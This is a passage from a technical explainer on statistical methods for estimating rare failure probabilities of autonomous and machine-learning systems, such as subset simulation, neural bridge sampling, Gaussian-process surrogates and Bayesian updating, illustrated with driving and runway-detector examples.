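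Suppose a chain in the second stage is at an error of 1.5 and the algorithm proposes a change to 1.9. An error of 1.9 is about half as likely in service, so the algorithm simulates the new test with probability 0.51. If it does, it keeps the test, because 1.9 is beyond the threshold of 1.28. If the proposed error is instead 1.1, which is more likely than 1.5, the algorithm always simulates it but finds that the score is not beyond the threshold. The chain then stays at 1.5 and counts that test again. With several inputs, the algorithm decides on the change to each input separately before it runs the simulation. Each of the 100 starting tests produces a chain of ten tests, including itself.

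Neighbouring tests in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The squared relative error of one stage is

δ² = (1 + γ)(1 − p₀)/(p₀n)

γ measures the correlation within the chains. It is zero in the first stage, where the tests are independent. If the tests were independent in all four stages, each stage would add 0.009 to the squared relative error, for a total of 0.036 and a relative error of 19%. If γ is 2 in the three later stages, three tests there give as much information as one independent test. The total is then 0.009 + 3 × 0.027 = 0.09, for a relative error of 30%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 30 times as many runs for the same accuracy. This calculation treats the errors in different stages as unrelated, which is only roughly true because each stage starts from survivors of the previous one.

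Adaptive sampling's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. Beck and Zuev put it at a factor of about 800 for a failure probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability with a 10% error takes 100 million runs with plain sampling, so adaptive sampling would need about 125,000.

The size of the changes affects the correlation, because small changes give near-copies and large ones are mostly rejected, which makes the chain repeat the same test. Beck and Zuev recommend adjusting the size until the algorithm accepts 30% to 50% of changes, and *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) uses a target of 44%. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) notes that the method's accuracy can depend strongly on how close the chains come to producing independent tests. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system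 reliability* (2025) describes methods that replace the chain with importance sampling at each stage, and extends them to systems with several failure regions.

The estimate also has a small bias, because the same runs set the thresholds and estimate the probabilities. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* describes it as negligible beside the random error. More seriously, the paper warns that subset simulation can move in the wrong direction if the early events do not gradually take on the shape of the failure region. In the earlier example, pedestrians walking along the kerb would fill the first stages with low scores, leaving few runs for those who dash into the road.

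### Subset simulation on driving and vision systems

In 2025, Ji and colleagues applied subset simulation with an adaptive Markov chain to a driving system treated as a black box. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) write in *From Research to Practice* that the method starts from recorded car-following data and changes how the surrounding vehicles behave to produce rare scenarios in which failure is likely. They presented this study and 16 others on testing to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners considered most of the approaches promising but asked how realistic the generated scenarios were and how such methods cope with many inputs, since even simple traffic scenes have a large number of them. Running longer chains cannot settle whether the scenarios are realistic, because that depends on the traffic model from which the chains sample.

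Subset simulation also needs a score on which to set intermediate thresholds, but some systems, like the runway detector, return only a pass or a fail. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples. A neural network first turns each input into a list of numbers that separates failing examples from passing ones. A new input scores higher the closer its numbers are to those of the known failures, for example to their centre, so subset simulation raises the threshold at each stage instead of lowering it.

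Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on a network that reads handwritten digits by estimating how often a random perturbation of an image makes the network misread it. A million perturbations of each image provided the reference values. Over 100 images, the average reference probability was 0.00403, and the average absolute error of the five best scores was between 0.000011 and 0.000015. Conventional subset simulation gave an average probability of 0.0096, more than twice the reference, with an average error of 0.0057.

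The 400- to 500-fold improvement is partly due to a poor baseline. Wang and colleagues took the settings for conventional subset simulation from an earlier study and blame its error on a badly chosen threshold. SCARCE used about 660,000 to 715,000 evaluations, apparently per image, which is only about a third fewer than the reference values required. A failure probability of 0.4% is too high for subset simulation to save many evaluations. A tester would also need labelled failures first, and a type of failure missing from those examples might never get a high score. SCARCE's statistical guarantee limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true value, but an assessor would mainly worry about an estimate that is too low.

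### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the strict thresholds of subset simulation with a gradual penalty on passing tests. Each intermediate distribution multiplies p(x) by e^(−βs) for a passing test with robustness score s, and leaves p(x) unchanged for failures. This is the operational distribution when β is zero, and it approaches the ideal proposal as β grows. A passing test with a score of 2 keeps 14% of its original density when β is 1 and 0.005% when β is 5.

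The gradual change lets the algorithm use the gradient of the score, which is of no help at a strict threshold. One round consists of these steps:

1. The algorithm raises β as far as it can without leaving too few useful tests.
2. It redraws the current tests with replacement, so that those with low scores appear more often.
3. It moves each test by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a type of Markov chain that uses gradients to make longer moves. The gradient of p(x) keeps the tests plausible, while the gradient of the score leads them towards failure.
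4. It estimates how much of the total probability remains after the increase in β. For this it uses a "bridge", a distribution that overlaps with those before and after the increase.

The "neural" part is a normalising flow, a reversible neural network that transforms the tests so that they resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. This makes successive distributions overlap more and complicated failure regions easier to explore. When enough tests fail, the algorithm multiplies together the estimates from all the rounds and the fraction of the final tests that fail.

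Sinha and colleagues allowed each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table shows each method's typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the published mean-square error. Multilevel splitting is closely related to subset simulation.

| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
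|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 0.000016 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 0.000023 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 0.00024 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, AttentionAgentRacer | about 0.000025 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, WorldModelRacer | about 0.0000095 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on every system, but an error of 48% is still large. On the hill-climbing car, splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo because the failure region is so irregular that splitting's Markov chains explored it poorly. Researchers had formally verified this car's neural-network controller, but only for starts from rest. The failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues added a very small random starting speed.

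The two racing cars show why failure probabilities are worth estimating. Their average rewards were almost equal, at 903 and 899, but one was over twice as likely to have a disastrous race. The reference probabilities are uncertain because they are based on few failures. Each comes from 2 million plain runs, which at the stated probabilities would contain about 50 failures for one car and 19 for the other.

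The method needs gradients, which simulators that render camera images usually can't supply. For the racing cars, Sinha and colleagues estimated the gradients with a surrogate model. Their formula for the error also assumes a large number of tests and Markov chains that explore every failure region. An algorithm can calculate that error from a single run, but the result leaves out any failure region that its tests never reached.

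### How a missed region goes unnoticed

Suppose the system in the sensor example also fails when the error is −3.12 or below, which has a probability of 0.0009 and raises the total failure probability to 0.001. A tester who knows only about the failures at positive errors uses the same proposal as before, centred on 3.72, and runs 10,000 tests. The estimate is about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, with a reported relative error of 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.000096 to 0.000104, and more tests would only narrow it around the same wrong value.

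This proposal technically covers the other region, because a normal distribution's density is above zero everywhere, but a draw has only about a 4 in a trillion chance of landing there. The estimate is correct on average only because such a draw would have a weight of more than 100 million. In practice the tester never sees one, and because the reported error is calculated from the spread of the observed weights, it doesn't account for such draws.

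*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* proves that this happens in general for two regions on opposite sides of a normal distribution. It also tests several methods on an artificial problem with two inputs and two important failure points. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of these points. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although its reported error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions performed well, but someone testing a real system wouldn't know to choose two.

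A tester can repeat the procedure from different starting points, or build the proposal from the diverse failures found in earlier searches. Both make missing a region less likely, but neither measures the remaining risk.

### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture draws some of the tests from the operational distribution:

q(x) = α q_s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

Here q_s is the proposal aimed at known failures and α is its share of the tests. Since q(x) is never below (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half the tests come from each distribution, the largest possible weight is 2 instead of more than 100 million.

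In the example with two failure regions, about 5,000 of the 10,000 tests now come from the operational distribution. On average, 4.5 of them land in the region that the tester didn't know about, and the chance that none do is about 1%. Each test that lands there has a weight of about 2, which brings the average estimate up to the true value, 0.001. The relative error rises from 2% to around 40%, which reflects the uncertainty in the estimate far more accurately.

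A defensive mixture protects against unknown regions only as well as plain Monte Carlo with (1 − α)n runs. If the tester gives 90% of the tests to q_s, the chance of missing the larger region rises to 41%. If that region had a probability of 0.000009, the chance of missing it would be 96% even with an equal split.

### Upper bounds for systems that get steadily worse

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* avoids undetected underestimates by aiming for an upper bound on the failure probability. It assumes that the failure region is monotone, meaning that if the system fails under some conditions, it also fails when any of them becomes more severe.

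The earlier braking example has this property. A faster car and a nearer pedestrian both make a collision more likely. If the car stops in time from 16 metres per second with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, it will also stop from any lower speed with the pedestrian farther away. One passing test thus shows that all the conditions in a rectangle are safe. The conditions outside all the rectangles include every failure and some safe conditions, so their total probability is at least the failure probability.

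The remaining area has an edge with many corners, and importance sampling works poorly when the proposal needs a separate component for each one. The method therefore trains a neural network to produce a smoother edge, then shifts that edge until everything outside the rectangles counts as a possible failure. An optimiser finds the locally most likely points in this enlarged region, and the proposal has one normal distribution centred on each point.

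In the problem with two inputs, the network reduced the number of these points from 64 to two, the correct number. The bounds contained the true value throughout. When failures were rarest, the upper bound had a relative error of about 40% with the network and over 500% without it. This error measures how precisely the method estimates the bound, which may itself still be well above the failure probability.

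The guarantee depends on monotone failures and, in the form tested, on normally distributed inputs. The driving experiment used a car that follows another by a standard formula, with no trained component, and the paper describes even this case only as close to monotone. A runway detector could easily break the assumption. The invented detector from the start of this subject fails in a narrow band around 3.5 degrees but works again at 3.6 degrees. A passing test at 3.6 degrees would wrongly mark the band as safe, so the "upper" bound could be too low.

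### A bound that does not depend on the shape of the failure region

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound for any failure region. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a system is supposed to meet its requirement, such as the speeds and distances from which a car can avoid a collision. Engineers often calculate the set from a simplified model, so the system may fail from some of those conditions in a more detailed simulation.

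The method uses a Gaussian process to learn where the failures lie, builds a simple shape around them, and mixes a uniform distribution over that shape with the operational distribution. Because the mixture limits the weights, Dietrich and colleagues can divide the weighted results by the largest possible weight, W = 1/(1 − α), to bring them between 0 and 1. They then apply a known inequality for averages of such numbers. With a confidence of at least 1 − β, the failure probability is no higher than

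ε = Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)W/(3(n − 1))

Z is the importance-sampling estimate, and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The final term allows for failures that the sample might have missed.

In the example with two failure regions, a sample of 10,000 tests from an equal mixture misses the larger region completely in 1% of cases, and the estimate is then about 0.0001. At 95% confidence, the square-root term in the bound adds only 0.00001 to this estimate, but the final term adds 0.0017. The bound is therefore 0.0018, which is above the true value of 0.001.

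This protection makes the bound of little use for very rare failures. Even if every test passes, the bound's final term at 95% confidence is at least 8.6/n, compared with a bound of 3/n from plain runs. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the tester needs at least 8.6 million runs without a failure, or about 17 million with an equal mixture, instead of 3 million plain runs. The bound assumes nothing about where failures lie, so only tests from the operational distribution can limit the probability of a region that the proposal misses.

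The bound works better when failures are common enough to show up in the sample, and Dietrich and colleagues tested it only at failure probabilities near 1%. For a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, they ran a million tests, drew 15% of them from the learned region, and allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error. Their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the standard bound from plain sampling and a reference estimate of 0.0137 from 100 million runs. In a car-following example with a failure probability of 0.00845, their bound also approached the reference value faster. When the proposal matches the failures perfectly, they expect the gap between the bound and the true probability to shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of tests. With a defensive mixture, however, some tests always pass, so the variance never reaches zero and the slower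 rate eventually takes over.

The tester must also be able to calculate both densities, p(x) and q(x), and must draw the tests independently from a proposal fixed in advance. The runs used to learn the failure region therefore can't count towards n. The operational distribution must lie within the set under test, so the bound does not cover starting conditions outside it.

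## Can one surrogate model both find failures and estimate their probability?

In Dietrich and colleagues' method, the tests that locate the failures can't count towards the probability estimate, so the tester needs a second set. Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues developed and applied to the runway detector, uses one set of tests for both. It fits a surrogate model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next tests. When the budget runs out, it calculates the failure probability from the surrogate's predictions. This works very well on small problems with known answers, but any mistake in the surrogate carries over to the estimate.

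### Gaussian processes

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value for each untested input and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar inputs give similar results. The kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the results at two inputs are related. Moss and colleagues chose one that fades exponentially with distance:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ)

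Here s is the uncertainty before any testing, and ℓ is the distance over which the relationship fades. They set both to about 0.9.

After some tests with results y, the prediction at an untested input x is a normal distribution with

mean = kᵀK⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

The vector k contains the kernel values between x and each test, and the matrix K contains those between every pair of tests. The mean is a weighted sum of the results, in which nearby tests usually count most. The variance depends on where the tests were but not on their results.

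Suppose we have run one test, with a result of 1. At a distance of 0.1 from it, the predicted value is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.40. At a distance of 1, the prediction falls to 0.33 and the standard deviation rises to 0.85. At a distance of 5, the test has almost no effect on either.

The runway detector returns only a hit or a miss, so Moss and colleagues turn each miss into a positive number and each hit into a negative number. They fit the Gaussian process to these numbers and convert its predictions into probabilities of failure. Far from any tested input, the predicted probability is close to 0.5.

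### Choosing the next test

Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest or lowest value of a function in few evaluations. It fits a Gaussian process, uses a formula called an acquisition function to pick the next input, evaluates the real function there, and refits. A common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, f̂(x) + λσ̂(x), where f̂ is the prediction, σ̂ its standard deviation and λ a constant. If λ is 1, an input with a prediction of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.9, while an input with a prediction of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.7. The first input scores higher because its true value could be much higher than predicted.

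*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses this loop to find critical driving scenarios by varying inputs such as the speeds of the car and an obstacle. Finding such scenarios is enough for falsification, but to estimate a failure probability, the surrogate also has to predict how far each failure region extends. Moss and colleagues therefore use three acquisition functions in every round. In the formulas below, f̂(x) is the predicted probability of failure, t is the round number and α is a constant.

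1. **Exploration** picks the input with the highest uncertainty, weighted by how common the input is in service: σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/(αt)).
2. **Boundary refinement** picks the input with the highest value of [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt)). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the predicted probability is 0.5, which is the predicted failure boundary.
3. **Failure sampling** draws a random input from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x). An input belongs to this region if f̂(x) + λσ̂(x) is at least 0.5.
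4. The tester runs the system on these three inputs, adds the results to the data and refits the surrogate.

Because of the exponent 1/(αt), the search starts with common conditions and spreads to rarer ones later. When α = 1, a 3-degree approach has about 66 million times the weight of a 6-degree approach in the first round, 6 times in the tenth and 1.2 times in the hundredth.

The table shows four invented candidates for the runway detector in round ten, all at the same distance from the runway. Here α is 1 and λ is 0.1, the λ value Moss and colleagues used. The formulas use p(x) relative to its value at 3 degrees.

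| Angle | Predicted probability of failure | Uncertainty | Exploration | Boundary refinement | Chance under failure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0° | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 3.8° | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 4.2° | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 17% |
| 5.0° | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Exploration picks 5 degrees, where the tester has run almost no tests. Boundary refinement picks 3.8 degrees, and failure sampling will probably pick it too. If the detector then misses the runway at 5 degrees, the refitted surrogate will predict more failures among steep approaches.

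After the last round, the method lays a fine grid over the input space, with 500 values for each of the two inputs, and calculates

estimated failure probability = Σ p(xᵢ)ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

where ĝ is 1 if the surrogate's predicted probability of failure is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This needs 250,000 predictions but no further runs of the system.

### Problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues tried the method on three invented problems with two inputs each. "Representative" has a failure region shaped like the runway detector's, "Squares" has two square regions, and "Mixture" has several rounded ones. The table compares different ways of choosing tests for the same Gaussian process, giving the relative error of the estimated failure probability after 999 tests. Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling both spread tests evenly.

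| Problem | Three acquisition functions | Uniform random | Latin hypercube | Sobol | Regular grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.7% | 26% | 45% | 51% | 58% |
| Squares | 0.7% | 17% | 24% | 27% | 26% |
| Mixture | 0.1% | 4.9% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Guided selection helped most on Representative, where even the most likely failure has a density about 4 million times lower than that of the most common conditions. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures there in about 250,000 runs. On Mixture, a regular grid did nearly as well as guided selection, probably because many failures occur under common conditions.

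A surrogate can be right across almost all of the input space and still estimate the failure probability poorly. With Latin hypercube sampling on Representative, the surrogate classified 99.2% of the space correctly, but its estimate was off by 45%. The misclassified 0.8% included conditions that accounted for much of the failure probability.

To find out what each acquisition function contributes, the researchers repeated Squares with only 90 tests and different combinations of the three.

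| Acquisition functions used | Share of tests that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone probably mapped the less likely square and missed the other. The most likely failure it found had about a tenth of the probability density of the most likely failure found with all three functions.

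At this budget, exploration alone estimated the probability almost as well as the full method. The difference of 0.8 points is an average over five repetitions, with no measure of spread, so it could easily be due to chance. Adding the other two functions clearly helped to find failures, raising the number from four to about 27 and giving engineers more to study.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues ran 999 tests on the runway detector over 333 rounds. The detector missed the runway in 571 tests, and these failures fell in several separate regions. They estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, a rate at which 999 random approaches would produce about six failures. Xwing, the aircraft company that funded the study, was using the work to support certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

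The 571 failures are results from the simulated system, so they don't depend on the surrogate being right. The probability estimate does depend on the surrogate, and nobody knows the true value. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but it could also settle on a wrong value if the search never entered one of the failure regions.

It would have been feasible to check the estimate by random sampling. If the true probability is near 0.0058, 10,000 random approaches would contain about 58 failures and give an independent estimate with a relative error of 13%. However, Moss and colleagues compared their method with plain Monte Carlo only on the artificial problems.

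### Errors that a larger sample of predictions can't remove

If I(x) is again the true result (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), the estimate from a very fine grid differs from the true failure probability by

∫ [ĝ(x) − I(x)] p(x) dx

This is the probability of false alarms minus the probability of failures that the surrogate misses. The two can partly cancel, but neither shrinks when the tester evaluates the surrogate at more points.

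The invented detector fails above 4 degrees and between 3.50 and 3.51 degrees, with a true failure probability of 2.8%. If no test lands in that narrower band, the surrogate will probably predict safety there and the estimate will be about 2.3%, however many predictions it uses. A grid with 500 values between 1 and 7 degrees has steps of 0.012 degrees, so it could skip the band even if the surrogate had learned it.

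For systems whose results vary at random, Moss and colleagues estimate the failure probability from actual test results, weighted by importance sampling, instead of from the surrogate's predictions, so running more tests reduces the error. They tried this on a simulated agent that must work out its position from noisy observations before stopping. About 9% of the guided runs failed, compared with 0.041% of random runs, and the probability estimate varied less than an estimate from random runs.

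A Gaussian process can also provide credible intervals for the failure probability. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) derives these intervals on the assumption that the simulator behaves like a random draw from a Gaussian process. A detector with a sudden narrow band of failures would be a very unlikely draw under most kernels, so the interval could easily exclude the true value.

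### Earlier methods and the regions they missed

Structural engineers had combined surrogates with guided testing long before this. According to the survey *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), the most prominent methods are efficient global reliability analysis, from 2008, and AK-MCS, from 2011. AK-MCS stands for active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, and Kriging is an older name for prediction with a Gaussian process. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) sets out its steps, which come down to these:

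1. Draw a large population of inputs from the operational distribution, without simulating them.
2. Simulate a few inputs and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness scores.
3. For every input in the population, calculate U = |predicted score|/standard deviation.
4. Simulate the input with the lowest U, refit, and repeat.
5. At the end, report the share of the population that the surrogate predicts will fail.

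A low U means the surrogate could easily be wrong about whether the input fails. An input with a predicted score of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 has a U of 1, so AK-MCS tests it before one with a predicted score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which has a U of 2. AK-MCS stops when every U is at least 2. The chance of misclassifying any one input is then at most 2.3%, provided the Gaussian process describes the system correctly (*CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis*, 2023).

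AK-MCS and Bayesian safety validation both estimate the failure probability by counting predicted failures, so the integral above describes the error of either method. Bayesian safety validation adds a separate exploration step and can learn from pass/fail results alone, whereas AK-MCS needs a numerical score for each test.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, tested such surrogates on problems including systems that fail if any one of several components fails, and so have several failure regions. Yeh counted a region as unlearned if the estimate of its probability was wrong by more than a factor of two. On three of these systems, choosing the next test with one common optimiser left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs. Choosing from a fixed population, as AK-MCS does, left regions unlearned less often.

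Across the study, 198 runs ended with an unlearned region, and all of them underestimated the total failure probability. Most ran out of budget before meeting the stopping rule, which at least warns the tester. But 17 runs met the rule, which required an estimated relative error of 2% or less, even though their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true value.

The rule failed because it uses the surrogate's own uncertainty. It adds up the probability of misclassification over the population and divides by the number of predicted failures. Where the surrogate confidently predicts safety, each input adds almost nothing to the sum, even if the system fails there. Yeh recommends checking whether the tests cover all the regions, but in the experiments the components that could fail were known in advance, and someone testing a neural network has no such list.

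Yeh also found that clustering tests around the most likely failure can make the estimate too low, and suspects that weighting the choice of tests by p(x) contributes to this. Bayesian safety validation, which Yeh did not test, also uses this kind of weighting, but weakens it each round.

*AK-MCS-C2* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process's error estimates with conformal prediction, which sets the margin of error from the model's errors on tests left out of the fit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the Gaussian process being correct. But such guarantees usually hold only on average over inputs like those tested, so the margin could still be wrong throughout a small region.

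### Correcting the surrogate with real runs

A tester can remove the surrogate's bias by running the system on a weighted sample of inputs and measuring how far the predictions are off. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, add two parts together:

- The first is the average of the surrogate's predictions over a very large number of inputs.
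- The second is the average difference between the true result and the prediction over the real runs, with importance-sampling weights.

In the invented case, the first part gives 2.3%. Of 1,000 real runs drawn from the operational distribution, about five will land in the narrow band. Each adds a thousandth to the estimate, raising it to about 2.8%. Each prediction must come from a surrogate that has not yet been fitted to that run, because a Gaussian process reproduces the results it was fitted to, and the difference between prediction and result would vanish.

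Renganathan and Booth use the same runs to improve both the surrogate and the proposal distribution, which is a defensive mixture. On a problem with two inputs and four failure regions, the five starting runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. With a stricter failure threshold on the same problem, the true probability was about 0.00009, and the estimate settled close to it after about 200 runs. For a rotating shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 0.0000047, the estimate settled close to the true value in fewer than 100 runs.

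They write that their method "won't miss any failure regions", but the proof applies only as the number of tests grows without limit. In a run of 100 tests, a defensive mixture could easily miss a small region far from the known failures. The method in this form also needs a continuous score and continuous inputs. All four systems were formulas with no trained components.

### More inputs and several simulators

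Fitting a Gaussian process to n tests takes time proportional to n³, so a single fit to 10,000 tests takes about 1,000 times as long as a fit to 999. Bayesian safety validation refits after every three tests. If each fit starts from scratch, running ten times as many tests takes about 10,000 times as much total fitting time. With six inputs, a grid of 500 values per input would also require about 16 million billion predictions. For such cases, Moss and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with adaptive importance sampling.

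A surrogate can still work with many inputs if the score varies smoothly. In Yeh's study, the methods that chose test points from a fixed population had a median error of about 1.2% after roughly 1,100 runs on a formula with 100 inputs and one failure region. A hybrid optimiser that searched the continuous space had a median error of over 60% on the same problem.

Another option is to reduce the number of inputs first. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) does this without gradients, by looking for a few combinations of inputs that explain most of the variation in the score. This could miss an input that matters only in rare conditions.

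Testers can also save computing time by combining a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a standard formula for this:

detailed result = ρ × simple result + δ(x)

ρ is a constant, and δ(x) is a second Gaussian process that learns the remaining difference. Suppose the simple simulator predicts that a car stops 10 metres from a pedestrian, ρ is 0.9 and δ is −2 metres. The prediction for the detailed simulator is then 7 metres. If δ varies smoothly, a few detailed runs are enough to learn it.

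*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) fits one Gaussian process to several simulators and chooses the next condition and the simulator to run it on. For estimating a failure boundary, *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) recommends the simulator that needs less compute whenever a run on it would greatly reduce the relevant uncertainty relative to the compute it uses.

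The surrogate can itself serve as the fast simulator. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (2025) uses a surrogate this way and samples different parts of the input space separately, because ordinary ways of combining fast and slow simulations can be inefficient when failures are rare.

A complete driving system may behave in ways too complicated for a surrogate to learn well. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier to predict whether a simple and a detailed simulator would agree on the result of a scenario. The search uses the simple simulator when the classifier predicts agreement and the detailed one otherwise. Across two driving systems and three types of scenario, it found on average 1.6 times as many failures, confirmed in the detailed simulator, as testing with a surrogate of the driving system.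 It found 2.1 times as many as testing with the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

These gains came even though the simple simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones. The search can still wrongly record a pass if the classifier predicts that the two simulators will agree on a scenario where the system fails only in the detailed one. SimFusion doesn't estimate a failure probability, so a tester would need a separate set of runs for that.

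## How does Bayesian updating turn test results into a claim about failure probability?

An assessor usually has to judge whether the failure probability is below some limit, such as one in a thousand, and how certain that is. In Bayesian updating, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure probability is before testing. After the tests, the assessor multiplies the plausibility of each value by the probability that it would have produced the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, and the share of it below the limit is the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below the limit.

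### The beta-binomial update

When each test either passes or fails, the usual prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b set the shape of the beta prior. If each test fails independently with probability p, the probability of k failures in n tests is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying this by the prior gives a beta posterior with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so the assessor only has to add the number of failures to a and the number of passes to b. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

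If a and b are both 1, the prior is uniform, so all failure probabilities are equally plausible before testing. If the system is then tested on n demands, or occasions on which it has to act, and never fails, the posterior probability that p is above a limit L is (1 − L)^(n+1). For a limit of one in a thousand, this falls to 1% when n + 1 is ln 0.01/ln 0.999, or about 4,603, so 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below the limit. The same claim needs about 6,600 demands if there is one failure and about 8,400 if there are two.

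The classical calculation behind the 3/n rule gives almost the same number, 4,603, but it puts an upper bound on the probability that an unsafe system would pass every test. The Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the system is safe given the test results, which depends on the prior.

The uniform prior is not neutral, since it assumes a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which sets a and b to 0.5 and appears in some regulatory guidance. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on very small failure probabilities than the uniform prior does, so about 3,300 demands without a failure are enough for the 99% claim.

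### Why failures found by search can't be counted this way

Like the 3/n rule, the update is valid only if the tests are independent and come from the operational distribution. Moss and colleagues' 999 tests of the runway detector did not come from this distribution, because their method steered many of them towards suspected failures. With a uniform prior, the 571 misses would give a posterior mean failure probability of 572/1,001, or 0.57. The study's estimate, which weights conditions by how common they are in service, is 0.0058, about a hundred times lower.

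The calculation would also look precise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.60, and more tests of the same kind would narrow it further.

### Updating each part of the input space separately

The results of a search are still useful for deciding where to test. The assessor can use them as follows:

1. Divide the input space into parts, for example a region around the known failures and everything else.
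2. Fix the division, and calculate the probability of each part under the operational distribution.
3. Draw new tests at random inside each part, following the operational distribution within it.
4. Update a separate beta distribution for each part, using only the new tests.
5. Multiply each part's failure probability by its operational probability, and add up the results.

Suppose the region around the known failures accounts for 1% of conditions in service. The assessor starts with a uniform prior in each part.

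| Part | Operational probability | New tests | Failures | Posterior mean | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the known failures | 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 21/102 = 0.206 | 0.00206 |
| Everything else | 0.99 | 2,000 | 0 | 1/2,002 = 0.0005 | 0.00049 |

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the contributions, about 0.0026. Together, the two posterior distributions give 95% confidence that the true value is below about 0.0037. Pooling the counts instead (20 failures in 2,100 tests) would have given an estimate of about 0.01, nearly four times as high.

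The tests have to be new because the assessor used the old ones to draw the boundary. Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of cases, scattered evenly over the whole input space, and 1,000 random tests contain five failures. If the assessor draws small boxes around those five points, the other 995 tests all lie outside the boxes, and all of them passed. Reusing those 995 tests would suggest that the region outside is almost free of failures. But in 2,000 new tests there, about ten would fail.

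The estimate also depends on the number of parts. If the assessor divided "everything else" into 100 equally likely parts and ran 20 of the 2,000 tests in each, still with no failures, each part would have a posterior mean of 1/22, and together they would contribute 0.045 instead of 0.0005. Under the uniform prior, an untested part has an expected failure probability of one half, and 20 tests aren't enough to outweigh that. With many parts, the assessor needs either a better-founded prior or a reason to count results in one part towards its neighbours.

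Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies an update of this kind to self-driving cars, where the parts are operating conditions such as motorways or heavy rain. He credits Keith Miller and colleagues with probably the first such method for software, published in 1992.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

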